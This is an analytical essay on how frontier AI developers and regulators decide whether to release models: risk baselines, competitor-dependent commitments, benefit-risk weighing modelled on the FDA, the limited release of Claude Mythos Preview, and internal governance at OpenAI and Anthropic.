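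OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology and chemistry by how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited use of 2021 tools. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so this baseline excludes all the popular chatbots, and a new model can reach High even if it helps novices no more than the other chatbots on the market do. OpenAI kept this baseline in the governance document it wrote in 2026 for European and Californian law. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons of mass destruction is similar. According to METR, it counts harm beyond a baseline without generative AI.

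For AI self-improvement, OpenAI uses a later date and measures a model's help against how its researchers worked in 2024.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected to the whole set of tests, all of which a danger must pass before OpenAI tracks it. The danger must be net new, plausible, measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The net-new test is less worrying than the others, because a familiar crime can still pass it if AI makes the crime possible on a new scale or at a much lower cost.

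Each year, a fixed date becomes harder to use as a baseline. To measure uplift over 2021 tools, researchers need a comparison group that uses only those tools. But search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and volunteers may have learned some of what they know from chatbots. By 2030 it may be hard to find anyone whose performance shows what a novice could do in 2021.

### Baselines drawn from earlier and competing models

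The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer do less testing and go without outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. The reference model must normally have been through the full risk assessment, and the developer must know it well, which in practice usually means having built it. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of dangerous capability, within a small margin of error, and the developer must have no reason to expect it to create new ways for harm to occur. Small gains in capability don't count against the new model if they add no material risk.

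This provision suits a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model. A true successor will usually fail the test, because developers build successors to score higher.

Anyone who uses a predecessor as the baseline has to decide whether to include its safeguards. The harm people suffer today comes from the predecessor as deployed, with its filters and account bans in place. If a developer tests both models with the safeguards off, it learns how their capabilities differ but not how much harm switching to the new model would add. If the predecessor stays on sale, attackers can use both models, so the calculation has to include both sets of safeguards.

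Meta uses a wider comparison group. For each new model, it picks a *reference class* of comparable models, both its own and other companies'. Under the framework it adopted in February 2025 (Meta, 2025), the reference class helped the company decide which tests to run and which safeguards to use, partly by looking at the safeguards on existing models in the class. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds that Meta will also test the reference models and publish their results beside the new model's, so outsiders will be able to see at least some of what the new model adds.

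Meta also changed its threshold. In 2025, a model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe. Taken literally, that wording excludes two models that could each guide an attacker through the same steps, because neither would uniquely enable the attack. Each developer could cite the other's model to argue that its own was below the critical level. The second version instead refers to models that would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, which more than one model can do.

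### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also covers the case where a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened. It could then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

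The requirement to stay ahead of the rival prevents developers from using the clause to lower their safeguards in turn without end. Suppose that two developers both adopt it and one has weaker safeguards. The developer with stronger safeguards may weaken them until they are only slightly better than the other's, but the other can't use the clause to lower its own, because they would not exceed its rival's. The least careful company therefore sets the minimum for the rest. If that company lowers its standards for some other reason, the others may lower theirs too.

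A less noticeable passage has no such conditions. Whenever OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework doesn't specify how much weight this risk gets, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce that it affected the decision. The revision that OpenAI promised in August may change both passages.

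Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had previously promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this included a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others, and the second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the second list if other developers didn't.

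The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It reasons that if one pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

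Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on competitors. It promises to follow the industry-wide list when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that pauses would no longer apply if the company believed it had no lead over its competitors. Anthropic kept the appendix with these commitments in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

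The change to Anthropic's policy was formally smaller than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that the promise to pause was binding.

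Anthropic predicts that a pause would leave the world less safe, which is different from claiming that its models are no worse than anyone else's. The prediction depends on how quickly rivals would take over the customers and how much safety research would stop, and the policy estimates neither. A conditional promise can still be useful. If every leading developer promised to pause when the others did, and each could verify that the others had paused, none would fall behind the others by keeping its promise. But if no one can verify a pause, or even one leading developer makes no such promise, all of them can carry on without breaking any commitment. Anthropic says the best way to put its industry-wide list into effect would probably be through outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers.

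### The release of gpt-oss behind the frontier

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) says OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was less capable than the best closed models. These included OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later.

Being less capable than the best closed model is weak evidence that an open model is safe. GPT-5 runs behind filters and monitoring that don't cover downloaded copies of gpt-oss, so an attacker might get more help from the weaker model. Existing open models are a better baseline, and OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with them. The gpt-oss model card reports that OpenAI retrained the larger version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and that it still didn't reach the company's threshold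 for High capability. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the retrained version. The release therefore met a fixed standard as well as a comparative one, so the decision is easier to defend than if OpenAI had relied on the gap with GPT-5.

AI Frontiers argued against making that gap permanent in its commentary. In its view, users who can get the best AI only through a few companies' paid services can't inspect it, adapt it or keep their data private. It called on governments to allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is strong evidence of a serious risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It saw little evidence in 2025 that open models had materially increased catastrophic risk over the baseline.

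People who worry more about catastrophe can object to the same rule for the opposite reason. Requiring a model to stay behind the frontier delays its release but doesn't limit how dangerous it can be. If a company may publish any model that is a year behind the best closed one, it could publish the equivalent of Astra in September 2027, however dangerous it still was. The delay would help only if defenders had fixed enough of their systems by then.

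### How small increases add up

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer may release a successor if it adds no more than 10% to the risk of its predecessor. Call the first model's risk 100. After n releases that each use the full allowance, the risk is

100 × 1.1ⁿ.

Suppose the first model has a risk of 100 and each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the one before. If each uses its full allowance, the second model has a risk of 110, the third 121 and the fourth 133. After seven such releases the risk has nearly doubled, to 195, although every release passed its test. A developer that releases a model every three months would reach that level in under two years. With a stricter allowance of 5%, the risk would nearly double after fourteen releases.

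Now suppose two developers, A and B, both start at 100, and each may go up to 10% above the other's current model.

| Release | Developer | Rival's risk at the time | Risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | B | 110 | 121 |
| 3 | A | 121 | 133 |
| 4 | B | 133 | 146 |
| 5 | A | 146 | 161 |
| 6 | B | 161 | 177 |
| 7 | A | 177 | 195 |

A has released only four models here. If it had compared each one with its own previous model, it would have reached 146. Because it used its rival as the baseline, it has reached 195, and it can still truthfully say that it never went more than 10% above the market.

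Drift can happen even if both companies promise never to exceed each other's risk. Neither can examine the other's safeguards closely, so each has to estimate the other's risk. If each estimate is 10% too high and each company matches its own estimate, the risk levels are exactly the same as in the table. Stelling and colleagues warn that several developers' policies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the developers weaken their standards together.

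These calculations show what such a rule permits, not what will happen. A developer may use less than its allowance, better safeguards can make a successor safer than its predecessor, and defences outside the company can improve. But a supporter of comparison can't rely on any of this, because the rule doesn't require it.

### Trains and hip implants

Railways show that comparison with existing systems can work. French law requires a new rail or metro system to be at least as safe overall as existing systems that do a comparable job, so if builders can measure safety well, each new line maintains or raises the standard. EU railway rules let an engineer use an older system as a reference only if it has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today, which excludes systems that were approved only because earlier rules were weaker.

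The United States has long used a looser rule for medical devices. Since 1976, makers of most moderate-risk devices have been able to sell a new one, usually without a clinical trial, by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. That device may itself have qualified by comparison with an earlier one, and so on. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that this process could not reliably screen devices for safety, because regulators had never assessed the safety of most of the devices at the start of these chains. It recommended replacing the process.

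In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced one such chain of equivalence claims from an artificial hip back through 95 devices over more than five decades. DePuy, a unit of Johnson & Johnson, sold the hip without a clinical trial and recalled it in 2010 because it failed so often. Broader evidence comes from Kadakia and colleagues (2023), who studied devices that makers had recalled for the most serious safety reasons. They found that a device was about six times as likely to have such a recall if it had been cleared by comparison with a device that had also had one. Some of that difference may arise because new devices cite older ones of the same kind, such as heart pumps, and some kinds are riskier than others. Still, a maker could cite a seriously defective product as proof that its own was safe enough.

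AI developers are less able than railway engineers to use comparison well. A train design may run for decades before someone uses it as a reference, while a frontier model may have been on sale for only a few months when its successor is ready, so rare harms may not have occurred yet. The EU Code normally requires the reference model to have had a full assessment. This guards against long chains of comparisons, but it can't replace the evidence from years of use.

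### Ways to stop the baseline from moving

One remedy is to freeze the baseline, as OpenAI does by comparing new models with the tools of 2021. If every model must stay within 10% of the original 100, a developer that uses the whole allowance on one release has nothing left for the next. A frozen baseline also removes the advantage of following a careless rival. However, once several open models have passed the frozen limit, it still blocks a new model that would add nothing to the danger people face, which is the problem that led people to favour comparison. Whoever picks the date also decides how much existing AI risk to treat as normal. Choosing 2021 treats none of the risk from chatbots as normal, while choosing 2026 would include all of it.

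Another is to keep comparing each model with its predecessor but cap the cumulative risk. With a cap of 150 and increases of 10%, the fourth release would bring the total to 146, and the fifth, at 161, would exceed the cap. The developer would then have to improve its safeguards before it could release anything riskier, and any improvement would leave more room for later models. This is still a fixed limit on risk, so it requires the same difficult measurements as other fixed limits. Measurement errors also accumulate. If each release really adds 15% when the developer measures 10%, the true risk after four releases is 175, well above the cap.

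A cap on each company, like a limit on each release, leaves the total unlimited. A cap on the whole industry would avoid this, but someone would have to divide the allowance among competitors and decide what a newcomer gets.

The last remedy is a regular joint review of all models in use. It would estimate how much harm the models are likely to cause together and judge whether that total is acceptable, even if each new model added only a little. It could also test whether an attacker who fails with one model succeeds with another, which no developer can learn by studying only its own product. Meta's plan to test its reference class and OpenAI's practice of looking at rivals' deployments would supply some of the evidence, but each company chooses which models to look at, and neither has full access to its competitors' safeguards.

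Of these remedies, only a joint review measures the total risk directly. It should come first, because without it nobody can tell where to set a cap. It would also have to happen often, because a reviewer that finds the total too high can ask developers to tighten safeguards or withdraw hosted models, but can do nothing about weights already published.

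## The view that benefits and harms should be weighed against each other

A fixed limit on risk and a comparison with existing models both count only the harm a release would do. Supporters of weighing argue that this is incomplete, because withholding a model also harms people. If a model would help chemists find a drug three months sooner, some patients who could have lived will die during those three months. If it would find flaws in hospital software, attackers can use those flaws for as long as the model is withheld. People who would have earned more with its help lose that income.

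These losses are easy to overlook because nobody knows who suffers them. Suppose a new drug will save 40,000 lives a year, and delaying a model by three months also delays the drug by three months. Then 10,000 people die whom the drug would have saved, but no family can trace a death to the delay. If someone planned a poisoning with a chatbot, the victims would be known and there would be a developer to blame. Supporters of weighing think whoever decides should care equally about both kinds of death.

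People who hold this view also want the decision to depend on what a model is good for. They would accept more risk from a model that speeds up vaccine research than from one that makes slightly better advertising images.

### The expected-value rule

Under the expected-value rule, a developer should release a model now only if the benefit the release adds exceeds the expected harm it adds (the probability of each harm multiplied by its size). The surplus must also be larger than it would be with a delay or a limited release, because a release can do more good than harm and still be worse than waiting.

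Take some invented numbers. A model will be useful for 12 months, until a better one replaces it. On general release it adds $3 billion of benefit a month, and each month brings a 1 in 200 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is therefore $5 billion a month. For a general release,

net value = months in use × (monthly benefit − monthly chance of disaster × cost of disaster).

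Releasing the model now gives 12 × (3 − 5), a loss of $24 billion. Suppose a three-month delay would let defenders fix enough systems to cut the monthly chance of disaster to 1 in 1,000. The developer then gets only nine months of use, but the result is 9 × (3 − 1), a gain of $18 billion. Releasing the model only to carefully chosen users for the full 12 months might keep 40% of the benefit and 5% of the harm. That gives 14.4 − 3, a gain of $11.4 billion.

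Now suppose the chance of disaster starts at 1 in 1,000 a month and the delay only halves it.

| Plan | Chance starts at 1 in 200, delay cuts it to 1 in 1,000 | Chance starts at 1 in 1,000, delay cuts it to 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −$24 billion | +$24 billion |
| Three-month delay | +$18 billion | +$22.5 billion |
| Limited release | +$11.4 billion | +$13.8 billion |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

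In the second case, the delay gives up $9 billion of benefit to avoid $7.5 billion of expected harm, so releasing now is the best plan. If the delay had cut the chance to a fifth, as it did in the first case, waiting would have been better, at $25.2 billion compared with $24 billion. The decision therefore depends on both how dangerous the model is at the start and how much safer the delay makes the world.

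The result also depends on whether a delay eliminates benefits or only postpones them. The example assumes that the replacement arrives on a fixed date, so the delay eliminates three months of benefit. If the model's 12 useful months began whenever the developer released it, the delayed plan would be worth $24 billion in the first case and $30 billion in the second, and would be the better choice in both.

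A developer can also combine the plans. In the first case, it could start with three months of limited release and then release the model to everyone at the lower risk. That would yield about $20.9 billion, more than any single plan in the table, if defenders made as much progress as they would during a complete delay.

A fixed limit on risk can lead to a different choice. If the yearly chance of disaster could not exceed 1 in 1,000, only the limited release would be allowed in the second case, although it is worth $10.2 billion less than releasing now. This assumes that limiting access reduces the harm by making a disaster less likely rather than smaller.

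### Gains and losses that fall on different people

The people who benefit from a model are often not the people it harms. Adding benefits and harms together treats them as if the same person received both.

Economists often defend this kind of addition by pointing out that if the total is positive, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. But the winners seldom have to pay, and nobody can compensate the dead. Suppose a model gives a billion users $2 of benefit each and causes the deaths of 100 bystanders. At $10 million a life, the benefit is $2 billion and the harm is $1 billion, so the model counts as doing more good than harm. Many people would still say that a $2 benefit to each user doesn't justify 100 deaths.

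Supporters of weighing can reply that societies already accept such trades. Some people die on the roads every year so that others can travel faster. However, most people who risk dying on the roads also benefit from them. This defence is weaker for a model whose users live mainly in rich countries but which could help someone start a pandemic anywhere.

Measuring benefits in money counts an extra $1,000 the same for a rich household as for a poor one, though the poor household needs it more. Reviewers can correct for this by giving more weight to gains for poorer people. They should also report results separately for the developer, its customers and third parties before adding them up, so that readers can tell whether a favourable total depends on losses to people who gain nothing.

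### An estimate for open weights and biological weapons

In 2025, someone tried to weigh benefits and harms with numbers in a post on an online forum. Anthropic had just said it couldn't rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. The post considered what would happen if developers published the weights of models that could give amateurs this kind of help with biological weapons.

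The author estimated that open weights would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if developers kept the models on their own servers behind good safeguards. Most of these deaths came from a small extra chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author said had killed about 30 million people. The author thought open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate of 100,000 must include a larger increase or some deadlier pandemics.

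The author called the figure quite uncertain, largely because nobody knows how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are. A reader compared it with the historical record. If epidemics killed the same share of people today as they have on average since 1900, they would cause about 2.4 million deaths a year, and open weights would add roughly 4% to that total.

The author valued each death at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which put the harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, releasing the models' weights would have to raise GDP by about 0.1% to 1% more than keeping the same models on their developers' servers. The author doubted that it would.

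The author nevertheless concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the harms, because publishing weights would make AI systems less likely to take control from people. Published weights let researchers outside the companies examine and retrain models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity.

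With 8 billion people alive, an expected loss of 20% is 1.6 billion deaths. A year of open weights would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced that expected toll by about one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, or be sure it would be a reduction. The author accepted that open weights could also speed up AI progress in general, which would probably make things worse.

The author declined to campaign for publishing such weights because the deaths would bring only an uncertain reduction in a later risk. The author also thought a company would be acting aggressively if it published the weights without the agreement of an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly. The harms of open weights would probably outweigh the benefits once models could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

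### Very small chances of very large losses

Under the expected-value rule, a large enough disaster can outweigh everything else even if it is extremely unlikely. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of $80,000 trillion. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, the expected loss is $80 billion, more than twice the $36 billion of benefit that the model in the earlier example could provide over its lifetime. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is $80 million, a small fraction of that benefit.

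No test can distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from a one-in-a-billion chance, so whoever picks the number decides the result. To justify release, a developer could also claim a one-in-a-million chance that its model will prevent an extinction, and add $80 billion to the benefits.

One response is to ignore any probability below some minimum, but the minimum would be arbitrary and, like a limit on each release, would let small risks add up. A more practical response is to put a fixed limit on the largest harms and weigh benefits only against the rest. Reviewers can then use the expected-value rule where they have some evidence about probabilities, such as how often people use existing models for fraud. They would still have to decide which harms the limit should cover.

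### How the US drug regulator weighs benefits and risks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regularly weighs benefits against risks without reducing them to a single number. Under US law, it can approve a drug only if the drug is safe and effective. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that because every drug can have side effects, showing that a drug is safe means showing that its benefits outweigh its risks.

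FDA reviewers fill in a table with four rows. In each row, they record the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then write an overall conclusion. Reviewers of AI models could adapt the rows.

| Row in the FDA's table | What reviewers consider for a drug | Possible equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How serious the disease is and whom it affects | The problem the model would help with, such as flaws in hospital software |
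| Current treatment options | How well existing treatments work, and which patients they fail | What the predecessor, rival models and other tools already do |
| Benefit | How large the effect is, how long it lasts, who gains most and how good the trials were | Measured incremental benefit for particular groups of users |
| Risk and risk management | How severe, likely and reversible the side effects are, whether people might misuse the drug, and how well precautions would work | Incremental harm, and the residual risk with safeguards in place |

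The FDA describes the final judgement as qualitative and subjective. A drug company may add calculations, for example by surveying patients about which side effects they would accept for a given improvement. These calculations can inform the decision but don't determine it. The table's main advantage is that it separates evidence from conclusions, so someone who disagrees with a decision can tell whether they dispute the facts or how much those facts matter.

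The FDA tolerates more risk and uncertainty when a disease is serious and existing treatments don't work well. It tolerates less for preventive medicines, because the people who take them may be healthy. By the same reasoning, a model that finds dangerous software flaws no other tool can find could justify more risk than a slightly better chatbot. Reviewers also have to describe the existing alternatives before they look at the new product, which prevents a developer from choosing one baseline for harms and a more favorable one for benefits.

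The FDA can refuse a drug that some patients would willingly take if it expects more harm than benefit overall and can't tell in advance who would gain. It can also approve a drug only for a smaller group for whom the benefits outweigh the risks, even if the drug does more harm than good among patients in general. Limited release of an AI model applies the same idea.

For some drugs, the FDA also considers harm to people other than the patients. When it assesses opioid painkillers, it counts misuse, addiction and overdoses among others who might get the pills. This is the part of drug regulation most relevant to AI, because the worst harms from a model could fall on people who never used it.

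A drug company has to explain why the benefits exceed the risks, and the FDA makes its own assessment. Patients' willingness to accept the risks is not enough without substantial evidence that the drug works. The FDA also advises companies to specify their benefit-risk analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever one gives the answer they hoped for. An AI developer could likewise state before a release which benefits it expects, for whom, and how it will measure them.

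The general release of an AI model is harder to assess this way. A drug company applies to sell a drug for a stated use and can test it on patients with the disease. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and evidence that it helps programmers doesn't show that it helps doctors. Most of a drug's risk also falls on the patients who hope to benefit from it, so the FDA usually doesn't have to weigh one group's gains against another's deaths. The method is therefore best suited to a limited release for a particular purpose, because reviewers can identify the users, the benefit and the alternatives.

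### Benefits in Meta's frameworks

Meta has promised to weigh benefits but has published little about how it does so. Meta introduced the first version of its framework in February 2025 in *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, which said that the framework takes benefits into account. In the framework itself, however, Meta promised this only for models below the critical threshold.

Meta also said it would not release a model at its High risk level, one step below critical, until it had reduced the risk to moderate. Benefits could therefore affect a release decision only if the model, with any safeguards in place, gave attackers no significant help.

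In the second version of its policy, adopted in April 2026, Meta dropped the sentence about considering benefits below the critical threshold. It also removed the instructions to "Stop" at the critical level and "Do not release" at the high level. Meta may now go ahead at either level if safeguards reduce the risk to that of a moderate or lower model. A large benefit can't justify a residual risk above that limit, so the policy as written is now closer to a fixed limit than to a weighing of benefits and harms. For models at the lowest level, Meta says only that its final decisions may consider additional factors.

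Both versions have a nearly identical section on assessing benefits, although Meta now refers to AI's "potential" for benefits where it once wrote "tremendous potential". The section gives good reasons why benefits are hard to measure. Benefits and risks can appear over different periods, and a scientific discovery has many causes besides access to a model. Even when Meta can measure a gain in income or productivity, people may disagree about how much it matters to society. But the section doesn't describe a method for comparing benefits with risks, or give an example of a decision that benefits would change.

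The second version is more specific about who should get access. Meta says it will study whether a model that is very good at finding security flaws helps attackers or defenders more. It will also consider giving special access to defenders, such as major software companies and widely used open-source projects. It sees a similar case for letting trusted scientists use a model's chemical and biological abilities with fewer restrictions. In these plans, a model's benefits help determine who can use it and with which safeguards.

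### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made this kind of choice in April 2026, when it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but set aside up to $100 million in credits, so cost was probably not a serious obstacle for most participants.

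Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, explains why the company didn't release the model to everyone. Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that could cause severe harm. It also expected other developers to have equally capable models soon, so it wanted the defenders of the most important software to have a head start. Anthropic combined a limited release with a delay, planning a general release once it had better safeguards.

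Its choice of users makes sense under the expected-value rule. When the maker of a web browser fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the browser is safer, so a few dozen organisations can benefit billions of people. However, programmers and researchers elsewhere went without the model's other abilities. Neither the project's page nor the May update includes an estimate of how much they lost, so it's unclear whether the limited release kept 40% of the total benefit or much less.

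By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 rated high or critical. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's comparison comes closest to measuring incremental benefit because it uses an earlier model as the baseline. However, the two versions of Firefox may have contained different numbers of flaws, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

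Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The results show that finding many flaws can lead to far fewer fixes, which limits the benefit. The model found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of these 6,202, found that 90.6% were real, and confirmed that 62.4% were high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws at those levels to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

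Anthropic said the number of fixes was low partly because maintainers had not had the reports for long, and partly because its count missed some fixes that they made without a public notice. But it also acknowledged that the model was adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By contrast, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on general release, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code over three weeks. A model that is better at finding flaws may add little benefit for software that has too few people to fix them.

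Slow repairs also reduce the value of a delay. In the first case of the worked example, waiting was worthwhile because defenders cut the chance of disaster by four-fifths. If they fix only a small share of the flaws before general release, the second case may be more realistic, where waiting only halves the chance. Soon after the May update, TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reported that Anthropic intended to release Mythos in the coming weeks. In the same article, Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warned that each repair can show attackers how to exploit systems that have not yet installed it. In early June, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported that Anthropic was expanding the project beyond the first 50 or so partners. This would bring in more defenders but also create more places from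 which access could leak.

### When the seller estimates the benefit

Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model and benefits from a good reputation for security work. Outsiders have since checked some of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record in November. Anthropic had marked 217 of 37,966 reported findings as fixed, about 0.6%. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. It had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about their software.

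Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, presented the 217 fixes as the project's result after seven months. That figure probably understates the benefit, because the record appears to cover Anthropic's scans of open-source software and so would leave out repairs that partners made to their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the total. VulnCheck is also a security company with its own products to sell. Even so, its analysis shows why the number of flaws found is a poor measure of benefit, since attackers can still use a flaw that nobody has fixed.

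Exaggerating the benefits can easily change a decision. In the second case of the worked example, releasing now was the best plan, at $24 billion. If the true benefit is $1.5 billion a month, half of what the developer claims, releasing now is worth $6 billion, less than either the limited release ($6.6 billion) or the delay ($9 billion). Reviewers can guard against this by repeating the calculation with half the claimed benefit. If the ranking changes, they should ask for better evidence before approving the release.

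Developers can also overstate benefits by including things that suit their business. In its 2025 announcement, Meta counted innovation, competition and American technological leadership among the benefits of open-source AI, which it was already committed to publishing. Those benefits may be real, but they would support the release of almost any open model. A more useful claim would compare one specific model with what people already have. For a model like Mythos Preview, the developer could predict before release how many additional serious flaws maintainers will fix within six months, compared with what they would have fixed using its predecessor, and let an outside group count the fixes.

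## The case for leaving the decision with the developer

On the day of release, a developer's staff know far more about a model than anyone else. They chose the training data and saw which abilities appeared and when. They can test versions that outsiders rarely get, such as one that hardly ever refuses requests. An outside tester who has the model for two weeks can measure what it does, but may never learn which results surprised its developers.

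A developer that runs the servers can also act within hours. If a filter fails on a Friday night, the developer can switch off the affected feature before midnight, while a licensing board would have to call a meeting. The developer can then repair the fault by retraining the model or rewriting its filters, which a body that can only approve or reject a model can't do.

Each model also requires many decisions. Meta distinguishes internal, limited and controlled deployment (trying a model on a small share of users) from closed and open release, and one model may pass through several of these stages in several versions. An outside body that ruled on every step would need staff nearly as expert as the developer's own.

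Supporters add that the developer answers for the result. After a bad release, customers leave, victims sue, and everyone knows which company to blame. If outsiders shared the decision, the company could point to their approval, and the outsiders could say they had relied on the company's tests.

These arguments don't all support the same decisions. The need to act quickly is a good reason to let a developer shut down a model without permission, since a company that has to do this at night can't wait for approval. It does little to support letting the developer release a model without permission, because a release can nearly always wait a week.

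A developer's accountability for the result also means less as the harm grows, because shareholders never have to pay more than they invested. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion shortly before the company sold shares to the public. At $10 million a life, 150,000 deaths would wipe out all of that value, and a pandemic that killed 30 million people would cost 200 times as much.

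The strongest of these arguments is that the developer knows the model best. But the people who trained and tested the model have most of that knowledge, and they seldom make the final decision. Their knowledge helps only if the people who decide listen to them.

### Who advises, who decides and who can overrule

Five leading developers have published something about how they decide, in very different amounts of detail.

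| Company | Who advises | Who decides on a release | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors |
| Anthropic | Staff who prepare the risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | The board, on which an outside trust can replace three of the seven directors by itself |
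| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the case that a model is safe | An internal governance body, which the 2025 framework leaves open | Alphabet, as owner |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other fields | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | The chief executive and the board, through their ordinary authority over the company |
| xAI | Staff responsible for particular risks | Nobody named in the 2025 framework | SpaceX, as owner |

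### OpenAI's committee with the power to halt a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own safety leaders, recommends whether to release a model. OpenAI's framework leaves the decision to "leadership", which Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, identifies as the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a delegate.

The Safety and Security Committee ranks above them. OpenAI made it an independent oversight body in September 2024. The Decoder reported at the time that senior managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. OpenAI itself had granted this power and could have withdrawn it.

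The committee gained firmer authority in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. California's attorney general set conditions for not opposing the change, and OpenAI accepted them in a memorandum of understanding. According to Stokel-Walker, the memorandum confirms that the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The committee, now part of the foundation, can order changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

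The committee's power to halt such a model matters because OpenAI's framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the chief executive judges whether they do. The committee can disagree with him without showing that he broke a rule. However, the memorandum as described doesn't require the committee's consent for every release, so a release goes ahead if the committee does nothing.

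The committee's authority also depends on the memorandum staying in force. A critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. That is only a prediction, and the attorneys general could refuse.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's May 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. Before a release, their reports went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to balance shareholders' interests against the public's when a decision would have consequences far beyond Anthropic.

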